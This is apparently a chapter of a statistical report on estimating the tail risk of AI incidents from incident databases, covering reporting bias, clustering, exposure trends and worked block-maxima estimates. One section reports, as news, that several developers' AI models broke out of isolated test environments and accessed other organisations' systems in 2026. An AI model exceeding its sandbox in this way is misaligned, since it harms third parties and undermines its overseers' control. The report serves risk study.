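The exponent of about 2.53 in *RiskNet* describes the number of news reports per incident, which is easy to count. About 30% of the dataset's incidents have a single report, the average is 4.87 and the maximum is 151.

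The exponent is ambiguous even as a description of attention, because the paper doesn't specify whether it describes the probability of exactly x reports or of more than x. If it describes exactly x, the tail index α is one lower than the exponent, at 1.53, and an incident with 100 times as many reports is about 1,100 times rarer. If it describes more than x, α is 2.53 and such an incident is about 115,000 times rarer.

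The largest values also depend on how the software groups reports. For each report, it searches for possible matches in two ways and keeps the best 150 from each search. It adds a report to an incident only if the report matches every report already there. A preliminary run with a looser rule, which merged any chain of matches, put more than 260,000 reports into a single "incident", nearly as many as the final dataset contains. The strict rule seems to split incidents too often, since it produced 476 incidents on a test set with 351 known ones. The largest incident has 151 reports, one more than the limit of a single search. This suggests that the limit may have cut off the tail, although larger incidents are possible because the software combines two searches.

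Even a perfect count of reports would not give the tail of harm. If the number of reports grows as harm to the power c, the tail index of harm is c times the tail index of reports. For example, if reports grew with the square root of the number of victims (c = 0.5), the two readings of the exponent would give an α for harm of 0.77 or 1.27, and only the second implies a finite mean. Nobody has estimated c for AI incidents. It probably differs between countries and kinds of harm, and about two thirds of the reports that RiskNet grouped into incidents come from one commercial collection of Chinese news.

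### Which incidents enter the record

Mengesha and colleagues point out that databases built from news contain only a fraction of all AI harms. These databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English relative to chronic and diffuse ones. A fatal crash is much more likely to be recorded than a wrong answer that wastes a few hours of someone's time.

If the databases contain nearly every incident above some level of severity, an analyst can fit a curve to those incidents, and the missing smaller ones don't affect the tail index, α. But if the chance of being recorded still rises with severity within the range the analyst uses, the estimated α will be too low. For example, if that chance grows with the square root of the number of victims, from 1% for one victim to 100% for 10,000, a true α of 1.5 would look like about 1 within that range. An incident 100 times larger would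 seem 100 times rarer when it is really 1,000 times rarer, so the analyst would overestimate the risk of large events.

Selection also inflates the share of recorded incidents that are catastrophic. If a database contained every incident with more than 50 deaths but only one in a hundred of the others, its yearly number of catastrophes would be correct, but their share of recorded incidents would be nearly 100 times too high. Multiplying that share by a complete count of incidents, perhaps from companies' internal logs, would overestimate the number of catastrophes by the same factor.

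Omitting diffuse harm creates an error in the opposite direction. The MIT scale rates individual incidents, so it leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers. Small losses to millions of people could add up to more than any fraud in the databases without being recorded as an incident. If such cases are common among the largest harms, the recorded tail is too light. We don't know which of these errors is larger, so we have no clear reason to adjust an estimate of α up or down for selection.

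Companies know about many incidents that journalists never hear of, but they seldom mention them in their public filings. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the involved companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the companies had reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). The companies may have disclosed others elsewhere. The figure also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

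The law requires these filings to cover risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident at a company the size of Alphabet may be too small to qualify. If so, the severity at which an incident must be reported rises with the size of the company, and filings would be a poor basis for estimating a tail even if every company followed the rules.

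### What mandatory reporting adds and leaves out

Reporting laws could reduce the dependence on news coverage. Mengesha and colleagues describe the main ones:

| Law | Who has to report | What they have to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office |
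| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | The same kinds of event as in California |

As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. The European definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. The two state laws cover only the companies that develop the most advanced models, so a hospital or carmaker that uses AI has no duty to report under them.

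None of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports, and the EU's rules don't require the authorities receiving them to combine them. None of the datasets described above is built from these reports. In their 2026 paper, Allmendinger and colleagues still counted securities filings among the few public records of AI risks.

In principle, mandatory reports could be very valuable for estimating a tail, because the threshold method needs a complete list of events above a fixed severity, and a legal duty to report is one of the few ways to get one. The block-maxima method could use the same list if every block contained at least one event above the threshold.

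The state laws set their severity threshold too high. If companies have to report only catastrophic harm, there will be very few reports until catastrophes are common, too few to show how quickly incidents become rarer as severity increases. Lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to one would produce about 50 times as many reports if α is 1, and 2,500 times as many if α is 2. Each report would also need to give the number of deaths or the amount of money lost, because another list of severity ratings would have the same problems as the existing one.

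## How AI incidents cluster and how their causes change over time

Even with a complete list of AI incidents and a reliable figure for the harm in each, we would have to ask why incidents cluster and whether next year's will come from the same process as last year's before fitting a distribution to block maxima. Extreme value theory can handle clusters as long as the dependence between incidents fades with time, but a changing process is a much bigger problem.

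### Four causes of clustering

One flaw in an AI model can affect many users at once. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* gives the example of software contracts in which the seller takes on the customer's liability. If the model fails in a particular way, claims can arrive under every contract at the same time.

Attackers can also copy each other. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) assumes that each cyberattack temporarily makes further attacks more likely, and cites empirical support for this. Nobody seems to have measured imitation in AI incidents directly.

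Media attention can create a cluster in the record even when the harm isn't clustered. Abraham and colleagues found that when worldwide searches for "deepfake" were one standard deviation higher, the AI Incident Database contained 88% more deepfake incidents than expected, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

A search through old records can also uncover several past incidents at once. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, this led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. On 30 July, it disclosed three incidents in which its models had accessed other organisations' systems. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses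 real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations hadn't known.

Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. That month, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, describes the much larger search behind the company's full account. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of other kinds from the previous six months (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Google then confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three company systems in May. The testing company Irregular reportedly traced breaches involving all four developers' models to the same issue in its tests (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four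 AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

An analyst could count Irregular's issue as one incident, as four (one per developer) or as at least eight (one per breached system). The breaches were disclosed over seven weeks of summer, but most of them happened in May. The choice between disclosure and event dates would therefore affect monthly or quarterly blocks, but not yearly ones.

Shared flaws and imitation cause harms to happen close together, so those clusters remain however an analyst dates the incidents. Clusters that come from media attention or from searches for incidents are partly artefacts of the record. Dating incidents by when they happened removes the artificial bunching, but it can't add the incidents that nobody looked for.

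### Self-driving cars

Self-driving is one of the few areas where a public incident database can be checked against mandatory reports, because California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions within ten days. Abraham and colleagues took 75 self-driving incidents, covered by 565 news reports, from the AI Incident Database. The data run from July 2014 to February 2025, and 57% of those 128 months had no incident.

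Independent incidents would leave nearly as many empty months as the record shows, so the empty months are little evidence of clustering. If 75 incidents fell at random over 128 months, about 56% of months would be empty, compared with about 75% if the incidents came in pairs, with both in the same month. The variance of the monthly count was also only 1.2 times its mean, and the two would be equal for independent incidents at a constant rate.

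Elsewhere the paper gives a ratio of 12 to 14 for both of its case studies, which seems to come from counting by report date. Counting reports could produce such a ratio even if incidents were independent. The average incident has 7.5 reports, so if each incident's reports all appeared in the same month, the ratio would be at least 7.5, and higher if a few incidents got most of the coverage.

The mean delay between an incident and a report was 170 days. The lognormal curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days, but about 12% of delays exceed a year. Under that curve, sorting reports by publication date would put about 23% of them in a later calendar year than the incident.

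Sorting incidents by event date puts each one in the block when it happened, but leaves the most recent blocks incomplete. Abraham and colleagues use nowcasting, which scales up recent counts to allow for reports that haven't arrived yet. This helps with counts but does little for block maxima, because estimating that three incidents are missing doesn't show how severe they were.

The database's monthly incident counts correlated only weakly (0.123) with those from California's collision reports between January 2019 and February 2025. (The paper gives this overlap as 85 months, but the dates span 74.) The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. Allowing for a two-month delay raised the correlation to 0.199, the highest value for any shift of up to six months, but it was still not statistically significant.

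Abraham and colleagues also assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of incidents. The two series agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

Small monthly counts explain some of the weak correlation. If California averaged 11 collisions a month with a standard deviation of 6, and the database recorded one in fifteen at random, the correlation would be only about 0.4. The database also covers incidents outside California and events other than collisions.

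Block maxima don't require accurate counts, only that the database contains the worst crash of each period. Abraham and colleagues did not test whether it does, so their result is strong evidence against using the database to track frequency but much weaker evidence against using it for maxima.

Press coverage can diverge widely from events. In October 2023, the self-driving company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the California record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the level of self-driving incidents in the database was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, a difference the paper attributes to media coverage.

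It is also unclear whether the recorded rate was constant. In a regression designed for counts, the rate rose by 44% about every 37 months (95% interval 11% to 87%), or about 3.5-fold over the whole record. The straight-line fit mentioned in the first section showed no significant trend (p = 0.78). But its slope of 0.006 a month would add about 0.8 incidents a month by the end of the record, more than the overall average, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

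According to the paper, deployment grew roughly a hundredfold over the same period. If recorded incidents rose only 3.5-fold, either driving became far safer per mile, or the database came to include a much smaller share of incidents, or both.

### Deepfakes and the shift of March 2022

No authority collects reports of deepfakes, and there is no measure of exposure to them equivalent to miles driven. Abraham and colleagues therefore built a substitute index by counting the stars that users had given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and halving the weight of old stars every 24 months. They then fitted a regression to 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, adjusting for this index, online searches and a smooth trend over time, and looked for abrupt changes in what the regression left unexplained.

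The paper found a lasting shift in March 2022. The adjusted level had been low for five years and was higher on average for the remaining 43 months of data. Recorded incidents averaged 0.2 to 0.3 a month before the shift and 6.5 a month after it. The paper calls the change irreversible and reports that it still appears with different half-lives for the stars and different settings of the break-detection algorithm.

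The word "irreversible" seems too strong. In the paper's finer division of the same data, the final period, from February to September 2025, had 13.2 incidents a month, the most of any period. But its adjusted level was close to the historical average again, because the exposure index had risen so much. The date also depends on the adjustment, since raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged only in 2023. GitHub stars measure programmers' interest in a tool, not how many fakes people make with it, so the rise in raw counts is better established than the date or the adjusted level.

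### What this does to block maxima

A simple model shows how empty blocks and changing rates affect the maxima. Suppose that block t contains λ_t independent incidents on average, and that severities follow a power law above 1, the smallest severity that gets recorded. The expected number of incidents above x is then λ_t · x^(−α). The maximum is at most x when there are no such incidents, and so

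P(M_t ≤ x) = exp( −λ_t · x^(−α) ) for x of at least 1.

This is the Fréchet curve from the section on independent events, cut off at 1. At x = 1 the formula gives exp(−λ_t), the chance that the block is empty. The likelihood should include each empty block as a maximum known only to be below 1. Dropping empty blocks inflates the estimate of the typical maximum, and entering them as zeros makes it impossible to take logarithms.

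Longer blocks are less likely to be empty. At the self-driving record's average incident rate, 17% of quarters and 0.1% of years would have no incidents. But the record covers only ten full years, so yearly blocks would yield ten maxima.

A change in the rate λ_t also changes the size of the maxima, since their scale is λ_t^(1/α). The roughly 28-fold rise in recorded deepfakes would make the typical maximum 28 times larger at α = 1 and about 5 times larger at α = 2. Pooling maxima from before and after the rise would overestimate ξ by a factor of about 1.6, for the same reason as in the earlier example of a growing scale.

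Incidents are dependent when one changes the chance of another soon afterwards. Dependence alone does not change the long-run mix of calm and busy periods, so a long enough record averages over the clusters. If the process is non-stationary, however, that mix changes over time, and extra years of old data describe a process that no longer exists.

Clustering and permanent change often look the same in a short record. If calm and turbulent spells lasted ten years each, a twenty-year record containing one of each would look like a permanent change, but a thousand-year record of the same process would look stationary.

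For AI, growing exposure mainly changes how many incidents happen, while growing capability can change how severe they are. A model that drafts payment instructions can cause a large loss only if someone acts on them, but a model that makes the payments can cause one directly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that actuarial tables for AI will quickly go out of date.

### Adjusting for exposure and trends

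If incidents are proportional to exposure E_t, we can replace λ_t with c · E_t, where c is a constant to estimate. This exposure offset adds no parameters to the fit, since E_t is known. For the full GEV curve, we make the same adjustment by replacing r with relative exposure in the max-stability formulas, so a year with twice the exposure has a scale 2^ξ times as large.

An offset requires exposure data for every block, and such data are scarce even for self-driving cars. Abraham and colleagues had California's mileage for only 48 months, from December 2020 to November 2024. During those months, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles, although the incidents come from several places and the miles only from California. An analyst who used the offset would have to discard the 36 incidents outside those months, including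 the fatal crashes of 2016 and 2018, which are some of the most informative events for the tail.

For AI in general, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers would ideally measure use directly, by the number of calls to a model or the amount of text it processes. Even these measures would correct only for a rise in use. If a smaller share of incidents reaches the database, as may have happened with self-driving cars, the offset overcorrects.

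An analyst without exposure data could define each block as a fixed number of consecutive incidents, such as 100, instead of a year. The return level then applies to the next 100 incidents, so a yearly forecast also requires a forecast of how many incidents will occur that year.

The alternative is to let the parameters of the GEV distribution change over time. For heavy tails, a natural choice is a scale that grows at a constant rate b:

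log s_t = a + b · t.

With ten yearly maxima that are independent and exactly Fréchet, the standard error of b is about ξ/√82.5 per year. For the trend to have even a 50% chance of being statistically significant, the scale would have to grow about 2.6-fold between the first year and the last at ξ = 0.5, and about sevenfold at ξ = 1. A significance test on a ten-year record could therefore miss a large trend.

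Even if the scale of the maxima showed a clear trend, we couldn't tell the cause from the maxima alone, because more use, more complete reporting and more severe harm all raise the scale in the same way. The cause matters for forecasting because reporting can't add further growth once it is complete, whereas use and severity could keep growing.

The shape parameter may change too, and detecting that takes even more data. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) assesses whether the tail index of disaster losses changes over time. It starts from 2,341 recorded monetary losses and bases its tail estimate on the largest 118. The AI databases contain more incidents but very few comparable amounts.

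### Piecewise-stationary records

Some processes change in a regular way. Bücher and Zanger (2021), in *On the Disjoint and Sliding Block Maxima Method*, study records made up of separate seasons, such as the daily temperatures of successive summers. They assume that the series is stationary within each summer and that the summers are independent and have the same distribution.

A sliding block that starts in the middle of one summer ends in the middle of the next, so it joins two stretches of weather that were not consecutive. Its maximum doesn't have exactly the same distribution as the maximum of a single summer. Bücher and Zanger prove that this difference disappears as the blocks get longer, and that sliding blocks still give estimates with a smaller variance than disjoint blocks. In their simulations, both kinds of block gave about the same bias.

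The benefit would be small for AI harms. Bücher and Zanger found large improvements when ξ is negative, as it usually is for temperature, but only small ones when it is positive. Their fitting method, which uses probability-weighted moments, also requires ξ to be below 1, so it doesn't work for tails with an infinite mean.

The bigger obstacle is that the method assumes all summers have the same distribution. If we treated each generation of AI models as a season, we would have to assume that every generation fails in the same way. Bücher and Zanger do allow the location parameter of the temperature maxima to shift as the climate changes, but that works because climate scientists agree on what drives the shift and have measured it for a long time.

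### Self-exciting models

A Hawkes process models clustering directly, by letting each event raise the rate of later ones. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, write the rate at time t as

rate(t) = λ + Σ g(t − T_i),

where λ is a constant background rate, the sum runs over all past events T_i, and g describes how the effect of an event fades. The total area under g is the branching ratio η, the average number of further events that one event triggers directly. Each of those triggers η more, so the average cluster has

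1 + η + η² + … = 1/(1 − η)

events. That is two events at η = 0.5 and ten at η = 0.9. If η is 1 or more, the process isn't stationary.

In principle, this model could separate imitation, which would appear in η, from independent incidents, which would appear in λ. The standard fit needs many events and the exact time of each, and monthly counts require special methods. In *A new method for augmenting short time series*, Utkarsh, Shah and colleagues (2026) simulated ten Hawkes series of 30 events each, with η at about 0.57, and ten series of independent events. A single series was often too short to show which model had produced it, but pooling the ten series of each kind identified the correct model clearly.

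Pooling works only if the series share the same parameters. Utkarsh and colleagues developed it for pain episodes in patients with the same disease, but car crashes, deepfakes and chatbot failures probably don't trigger further incidents at the same rate. Abraham and colleagues considered a Hawkes model for their incidents and rejected it because they had too little data.

More data may not be enough to establish self-excitation. Gurjar and Camp (2026) studied 251 million security alerts from a university network in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*. They saw self-excitation in limited subsets, but their fitted models did not carry over to other severity levels or time scales, and they abandoned the models. A background rate that rises and falls produces bursts that look much like self-excitation. Most alerts are harmless, so these results are only indirect evidence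 about incidents.

Another weakness of the basic model for AI is that events can only make further events more likely. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended testing within nine days, which removed one source of further crashes. Deepfake tools, however, have no single operator who could suspend them. Laub and colleagues describe versions of the model in which events make later ones less likely.

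### Has anyone estimated the extremal index?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of θ, the extremal index, for AI incidents. The methods exist. *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (2026) describes the intervals estimator, which uses the gaps between events above a high threshold. If we measure time so that the average gap is 1, a gap is close to zero with probability 1 − θ, when both events belong to the same cluster. With probability θ it is a wait between clusters, which has an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ. The average squared gap is then θ · 2/θ² = 2/θ, which gives

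θ ≈ 2 × (average gap)² / (average squared gap),

with any value above 1 rounded down to 1.

Dating incidents by when they were disclosed can make separate incidents look clustered. Suppose six separate severe incidents happen in months 0, 4, 20, 22, 43 and 50. The gaps are 4, 16, 2, 21 and 7 months, and the formula gives 1.3, so the estimate is 1 and there is no sign of clustering. Now suppose that nobody noticed the incidents in months 20, 22 and 43 until the one in month 50 prompted a search. If the incidents are dated by disclosure, the gaps are 4, 46, 0, 0 and 0 months, and the estimate falls to 0.47, which suggests that the average cluster contains about two severe incidents.

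Real records have too few severe incidents for this. Only three of the 75 self-driving incidents have a severity rating above "minor", which leaves only two intervals between severe incidents. One of the three concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software, rather than a crash. Another is the Cruise accident, which Abraham and colleagues date to January 2023 in one place and October 2023 in another.

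The clustering of incidents in general also doesn't determine θ. Suppose that incidents come in groups of five but their severities are independent, as they might be if imitators choose unrelated targets. If one incident in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, a group with one exceedance has only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of containing another. Extreme incidents then almost always occur alone, and θ is close to 1. If instead each group comes from a single flaw and its five incidents are equally severe, θ is 0.2. A Hawkes model fitted only to the times of incidents can't distinguish these cases.

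### The worst incident and the total harm of a cluster

Block maxima usually describe the worst single incident, but the total harm of a cluster can be far larger. For example, if a flaw in a chatbot contributed to sixty separate deaths, the worst incident would have one death and the cluster would have sixty. The cluster would exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths, but whether it counts as a catastrophe depends on whether sixty deaths with one cause are "a single incident".

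The total severity of a cluster can also have a different tail from the severity of a single incident. If clusters contain similar numbers of incidents, and severities are independent and heavy-tailed, one incident usually accounts for most of a very large total. The total then has the same tail index α as a single incident, so it matters less which of the two is estimated.

The result changes if cluster sizes have a heavier tail than severities. Suppose severities have a tail index of 3 and the number of incidents per cluster has a tail index of 1.5. A very large total then usually comes from a cluster with a huge number of ordinary incidents, so totals also have a tail index of 1.5. A single incident 100 times larger is a million times rarer, but a total 100 times larger is only a thousand times rarer. An analyst who fitted a model only to the worst individual incidents would greatly underestimate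 the chance of a very large total.

Clustered harms seem a realistic concern for AI because one model can serve millions of people. In the liability contracts that *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* describes, a cap limits what the seller can lose on each customer, so the loss per contract has no heavy tail. But one failure can affect every contract, so the total loss can reach the cap times the number of customers.

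We could fit block maxima to cluster totals instead, but this requires grouping incidents by cause before adding up their harm. For Irregular's tests, the public learned of the common cause only after four companies had made separate disclosures. The totals would also have to include every small loss, so the method would lose the main advantage it has when records are incomplete.

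## A worked estimate from a record the size of the AI one

The numbers in this example are invented, but the record is about as long as the real one. Suppose an analyst has the death toll of the deadliest incident in each of 40 quarters, and a Fréchet distribution with ξ = 1 fits these maxima. Suppose also that the quarterly maximum has a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding 5 deaths. The analyst wants to estimate how likely a quarter is to have an incident that kills more than 50 people, the number in California's law, or more than 5,000.

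### From 5 deaths to 5,000

Above 5 deaths, the Fréchet curve is very close to a power law, so

P(quarterly maximum > x) ≈ (1/40) · (x/5)^(−1/ξ).

With ξ = 1, the chance of an event that kills at least 50 people is 1 in 400 per quarter, and the chance of one that kills at least 5,000 is 1 in 40,000. Over ten years, the chances are about 10% and 0.1%.

With k = 40 maxima, the best-case standard error of ξ is 0.78ξ/√k = 0.12, which gives a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.24. But if clusters often span several quarters, or if a quarter contains too few incidents for the curve to fit, the analyst has to use yearly blocks, which leaves only ten maxima. The table shows the formula's results for both ends of each interval.

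| Independent maxima | 95% interval for ξ | Chance per quarter of more than 50 deaths | Chance per quarter of more than 5,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.76 to 1.24 | 1 in 830 to 1 in 260 | 1 in 360,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 to 1.48 | 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 190 | 1 in 26 million to 1 in 4,200 |

With 40 maxima, the chance of more than 50 deaths is uncertain by a factor of about three, which is good enough for many decisions. The chance of more than 5,000 deaths is uncertain by a factor of 35 with 40 maxima and about 6,000 with ten.

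The table treats the 5-death level as known, so it understates the uncertainty. If the analyst estimates the level from the same 40 maxima, the 95% interval for the level runs from about 1.8 to 14 deaths. Errors in the level and in ξ also tend to go in the same direction, because one unusually bad quarter raises both. When both errors are included, the interval for 5,000 deaths runs from about 1 in 580,000 to 1 in 2,700, a factor of roughly 210.

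### Deaths come in whole numbers

The best-case standard error assumes that the analyst can tell a quarter with a severity of 0.1 from one with a severity of 0.3, but in a record of deaths both are zero. The fitted curve has a median of 0.18 deaths, and only 12% of quarters have a maximum of one death or more, so about 35 of the 40 quarters would have no deaths.

Suppose the analyst estimates the tail from the five quarters with at least one death. For a power law that starts at one death, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ is the average of the natural logarithms of those quarters' death counts. Its standard error is about ξ/√5, or 0.45, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.9, which is wider than the interval from ten ordinary maxima.

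Rounding loses more information. If we round a power law down to whole deaths, 50% of fatal incidents have exactly one death when α is 1, and 75% do when α is 2. Five fatal quarters are too few to distinguish 50% from 75% with any confidence.

An analyst could use a finer severity scale, such as money or a weighted count of injuries and deaths. This would make many more quarters informative, but the weights would influence the tail index, just as the numbers assigned to severity ratings do.

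### The weight of one entry

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are among the largest events in the AI incident databases. ABC News' *Key events in the troubled history of the Boeing 737 Max* lists 189 deaths in the October 2018 crash and 157 in the March 2019 crash, which confirms the total of 346.

We can test how much this entry affects the estimate by using the 16-value series that illustrated the max-spectrum. The largest value in that series was 16, and each doubling of it adds 3/16 to the estimate of ξ. The table shows the unweighted estimate of α for several ways of treating the crashes.

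| Treatment | Largest values in the series | Estimated α |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the crashes out | 16 | 1.14 |
| Count the first crash only | 189 | 0.65 |
| Count both as one incident | 346 | 0.59 |
| Count them as two neighbouring incidents | 189 and 157 | 0.83 |

Counting the crashes as one incident changes the mean severity from finite to infinite. An incident 100 times larger is about 190 times rarer if the crashes are left out, but only 15 times rarer if they are included.

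A series of only 16 values exaggerates the effect of one entry, so the 40 quarterly maxima give a fairer test. If all 40 were known exactly, raising the largest from 5 deaths to 346 would increase ξ only from 1 to about 1.07, and the chance of more than 5,000 deaths would roughly double, to 1 in 20,000. But if only five quarters have any deaths, the same change adds log(346/5)/5, or 0.85, to the average logarithm. ξ then rises to 1.85 and α falls to 0.54, so the estimate is about as sensitive to one entry as it was in the shorter series.

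Whether the crashes belong in the record depends on the definition of AI. The OECD monitor includes the flight-control software, and so does the AI Incident Database, in *Crashes with Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS)*. According to a CSET annotation in that entry, it is unclear whether the software used machine learning or just sophisticated rules, so the entry might not qualify under a definition that requires machine learning.

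The databases also differ in how many events they record. The AI Incident Database's main description covers only the first crash and its 189 deaths. The database lists the second crash as a "variant", its term for a similar case with the same causes, harms and system, and marks it as unreviewed. Software that reads only the main description would miss 157 deaths. The OECD monitor has two entries on the same two crashes, the one with 346 deaths and *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020), so an analyst who didn't check for duplicates could count the crashes twice.

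For block maxima, it seems better to count the crashes as two incidents. They happened more than four months apart on different continents, and the extremal index already describes extreme events with a shared cause. The choice also affects yearly maxima, because the crashes fall on either side of New Year. Counting them separately gives maxima of 189 deaths for 2018 and 157 for 2019. Counting them as one incident dated October 2018 gives 2018 a maximum of 346 and leaves 2019 with its next-deadliest incident, which may have killed only one person.

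### Other entries that could decide the answer

The bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 150 civilians, raises a similar problem to the 737 MAX. The AI Incident Database lists it as *Purportedly AI-Enabled Targeting System Was Reportedly Implicated in Deadly U.S. Strike*. The US military's targeting process reportedly used Palantir's Maven system with Anthropic's model Claude, but the school was on a target list and the mistake may have come from outdated data. If officers would have approved the same strike without AI, the event doesn't meet the database's own test for inclusion.

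The OECD monitor has several entries for this one strike:

- *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), dated 13 March, gives more than 175 deaths.
- *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), dated 18 March, gives 165 to 180.
- *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), dated 9 June, gives about 120 children.

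The duplicates affect a tail estimate, but the differences between these death counts hardly do. The third entry is dated 83 days after the second, so a rule that looks for duplicates only within 45 days, like the one Allmendinger and colleagues used, would miss the third entry if the rule relied on these dates. With quarterly blocks, the same strike could then be the maximum in both the first and second quarters of 2026.

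Some entries in the AI Incident Database have no usable number. Its *Lavender* page lists a single incident for the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza. The entry mentions allegations of high civilian casualties but gives no death count, and the role of AI in those deaths is disputed. The database also has one incident for Facebook's alleged failure to control hate speech that contributed to violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Both incidents cover long campaigns rather than single events. An analyst who drops such entries because they lack a number may be dropping the largest values in the record, which would bias the tail estimate.

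The most extreme example is the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. Google's warning system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9, when it was really 7.8, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Android Earthquake Alerts System Reportedly Underestimated Kahramanmaraş Earthquake*. TechSpot's *Google admits Android alert failure during 2023 Turkey earthquake* reports that more than 55,000 people died, and that the highest-level alert, which gives up to 35 seconds of warning, could have gone to ten million people, though only 469 users reportedly received it.

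The severity of this incident is the number of people a correct alert would have saved, which nobody knows. It is certainly far below 55,000, since 35 seconds is not enough for many people to leave a building. But software that extracts death counts from news reports could easily record all 55,000. With 55,000 as the largest value in the short series, α would be 0.32, and an incident 100 times larger would be only about four times rarer.

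### How the assumptions compare with real counts

Nobody appears to have published a count of fatal AI incidents by year. The closest is a count by kind in *Death by AI* (Tuovinen, 2026), based on a search of the three public databases for fatal and near-fatal incidents. Tuovinen found well over 30 fatal accidents involving autonomous vehicles, most of them Teslas, but in many of these it is unclear whether Autopilot was on. Tuovinen also found about 15 military incidents, but in several of them a person controlled the weapon remotely and no AI was involved. The search was exploratory, and Tuovinen doesn't claim that it is complete.

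Mandatory reports cover a narrower field. *Automotive Fleet*, a trade magazine, relays US figures of six people killed and five seriously injured in 392 crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems between July 2021 and mid-May 2022. At that rate, most quarters would have at least one death, whereas about 35 of the 40 quarters in the invented record have none.

More recent entries also involve single deaths. Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 includes a teenager in California who died of an overdose after reportedly seeking drug advice from ChatGPT, and the suicides of a man in Colorado and a chatbot user in Florida. All three died in 2025, so the counts for that year were still rising in 2026. Real quarterly maxima would therefore often be one or two deaths, and a few would be above 100. There would be little evidence about the range between.

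The assumed 5-death level looks too low unless we exclude the contested entries. In the AI Incident Database, two of the last 40 full quarters, the fourth of 2018 and the first of 2026, each include an incident with at least 150 deaths. If the true chance of a quarter's maximum exceeding 50 deaths were 1 in 400, we would see two or more such quarters in 40 only about one time in 200.

If we instead count both events as AI incidents, take the chance of reaching 150 deaths as 2 in 40, and keep ξ at 1, the chance of exceeding 5,000 is (2/40) × (150/5,000), or about 1 in 670 per quarter. This is 60 times the original estimate of 1 in 40,000 and well outside the interval from 40 maxima. Two decisions about what counts as an AI incident therefore change the result more than the statistical error in ξ does, and confidence intervals do not account for those decisions.

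The record can also change long after an event. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, many of them from earlier years, including the 2023 earthquake. Atherton warns that concentrations in a batch partly reflect the editors' research choices, such as a search of local news from Kosovo. An analyst who fitted quarterly maxima in April 2026 and again in August could find a different maximum for a quarter that ended three years earlier.

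### If exposure doubles every year

The example also assumes that AI use stays constant. Suppose instead that AI use doubled every year during the ten-year record and keeps doubling, while the number of incidents per use and the distribution of their severity don't change. The next ten years then contain 1,024 times as much AI use as the last ten. The expected number of incidents above 5,000 deaths rises from 0.001 to about 1.02, and the chance of at least one rises from 0.1% to 64%.

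That figure is right only if ξ is 1 after adjusting for exposure, because growing exposure inflates an unadjusted estimate. If exposure doubles every year for ten years, a true ξ of about 0.54 will look like 1. At 0.54, an incident 1,000 times larger is about 360,000 times rarer, and the chance of exceeding 5,000 deaths in the next decade is about 0.3%, even with 1,024 times the exposure. The same record and assumed growth can give a chance of 0.3% or 64%, depending on whether the analyst adjusted for exposure before estimating ξ.

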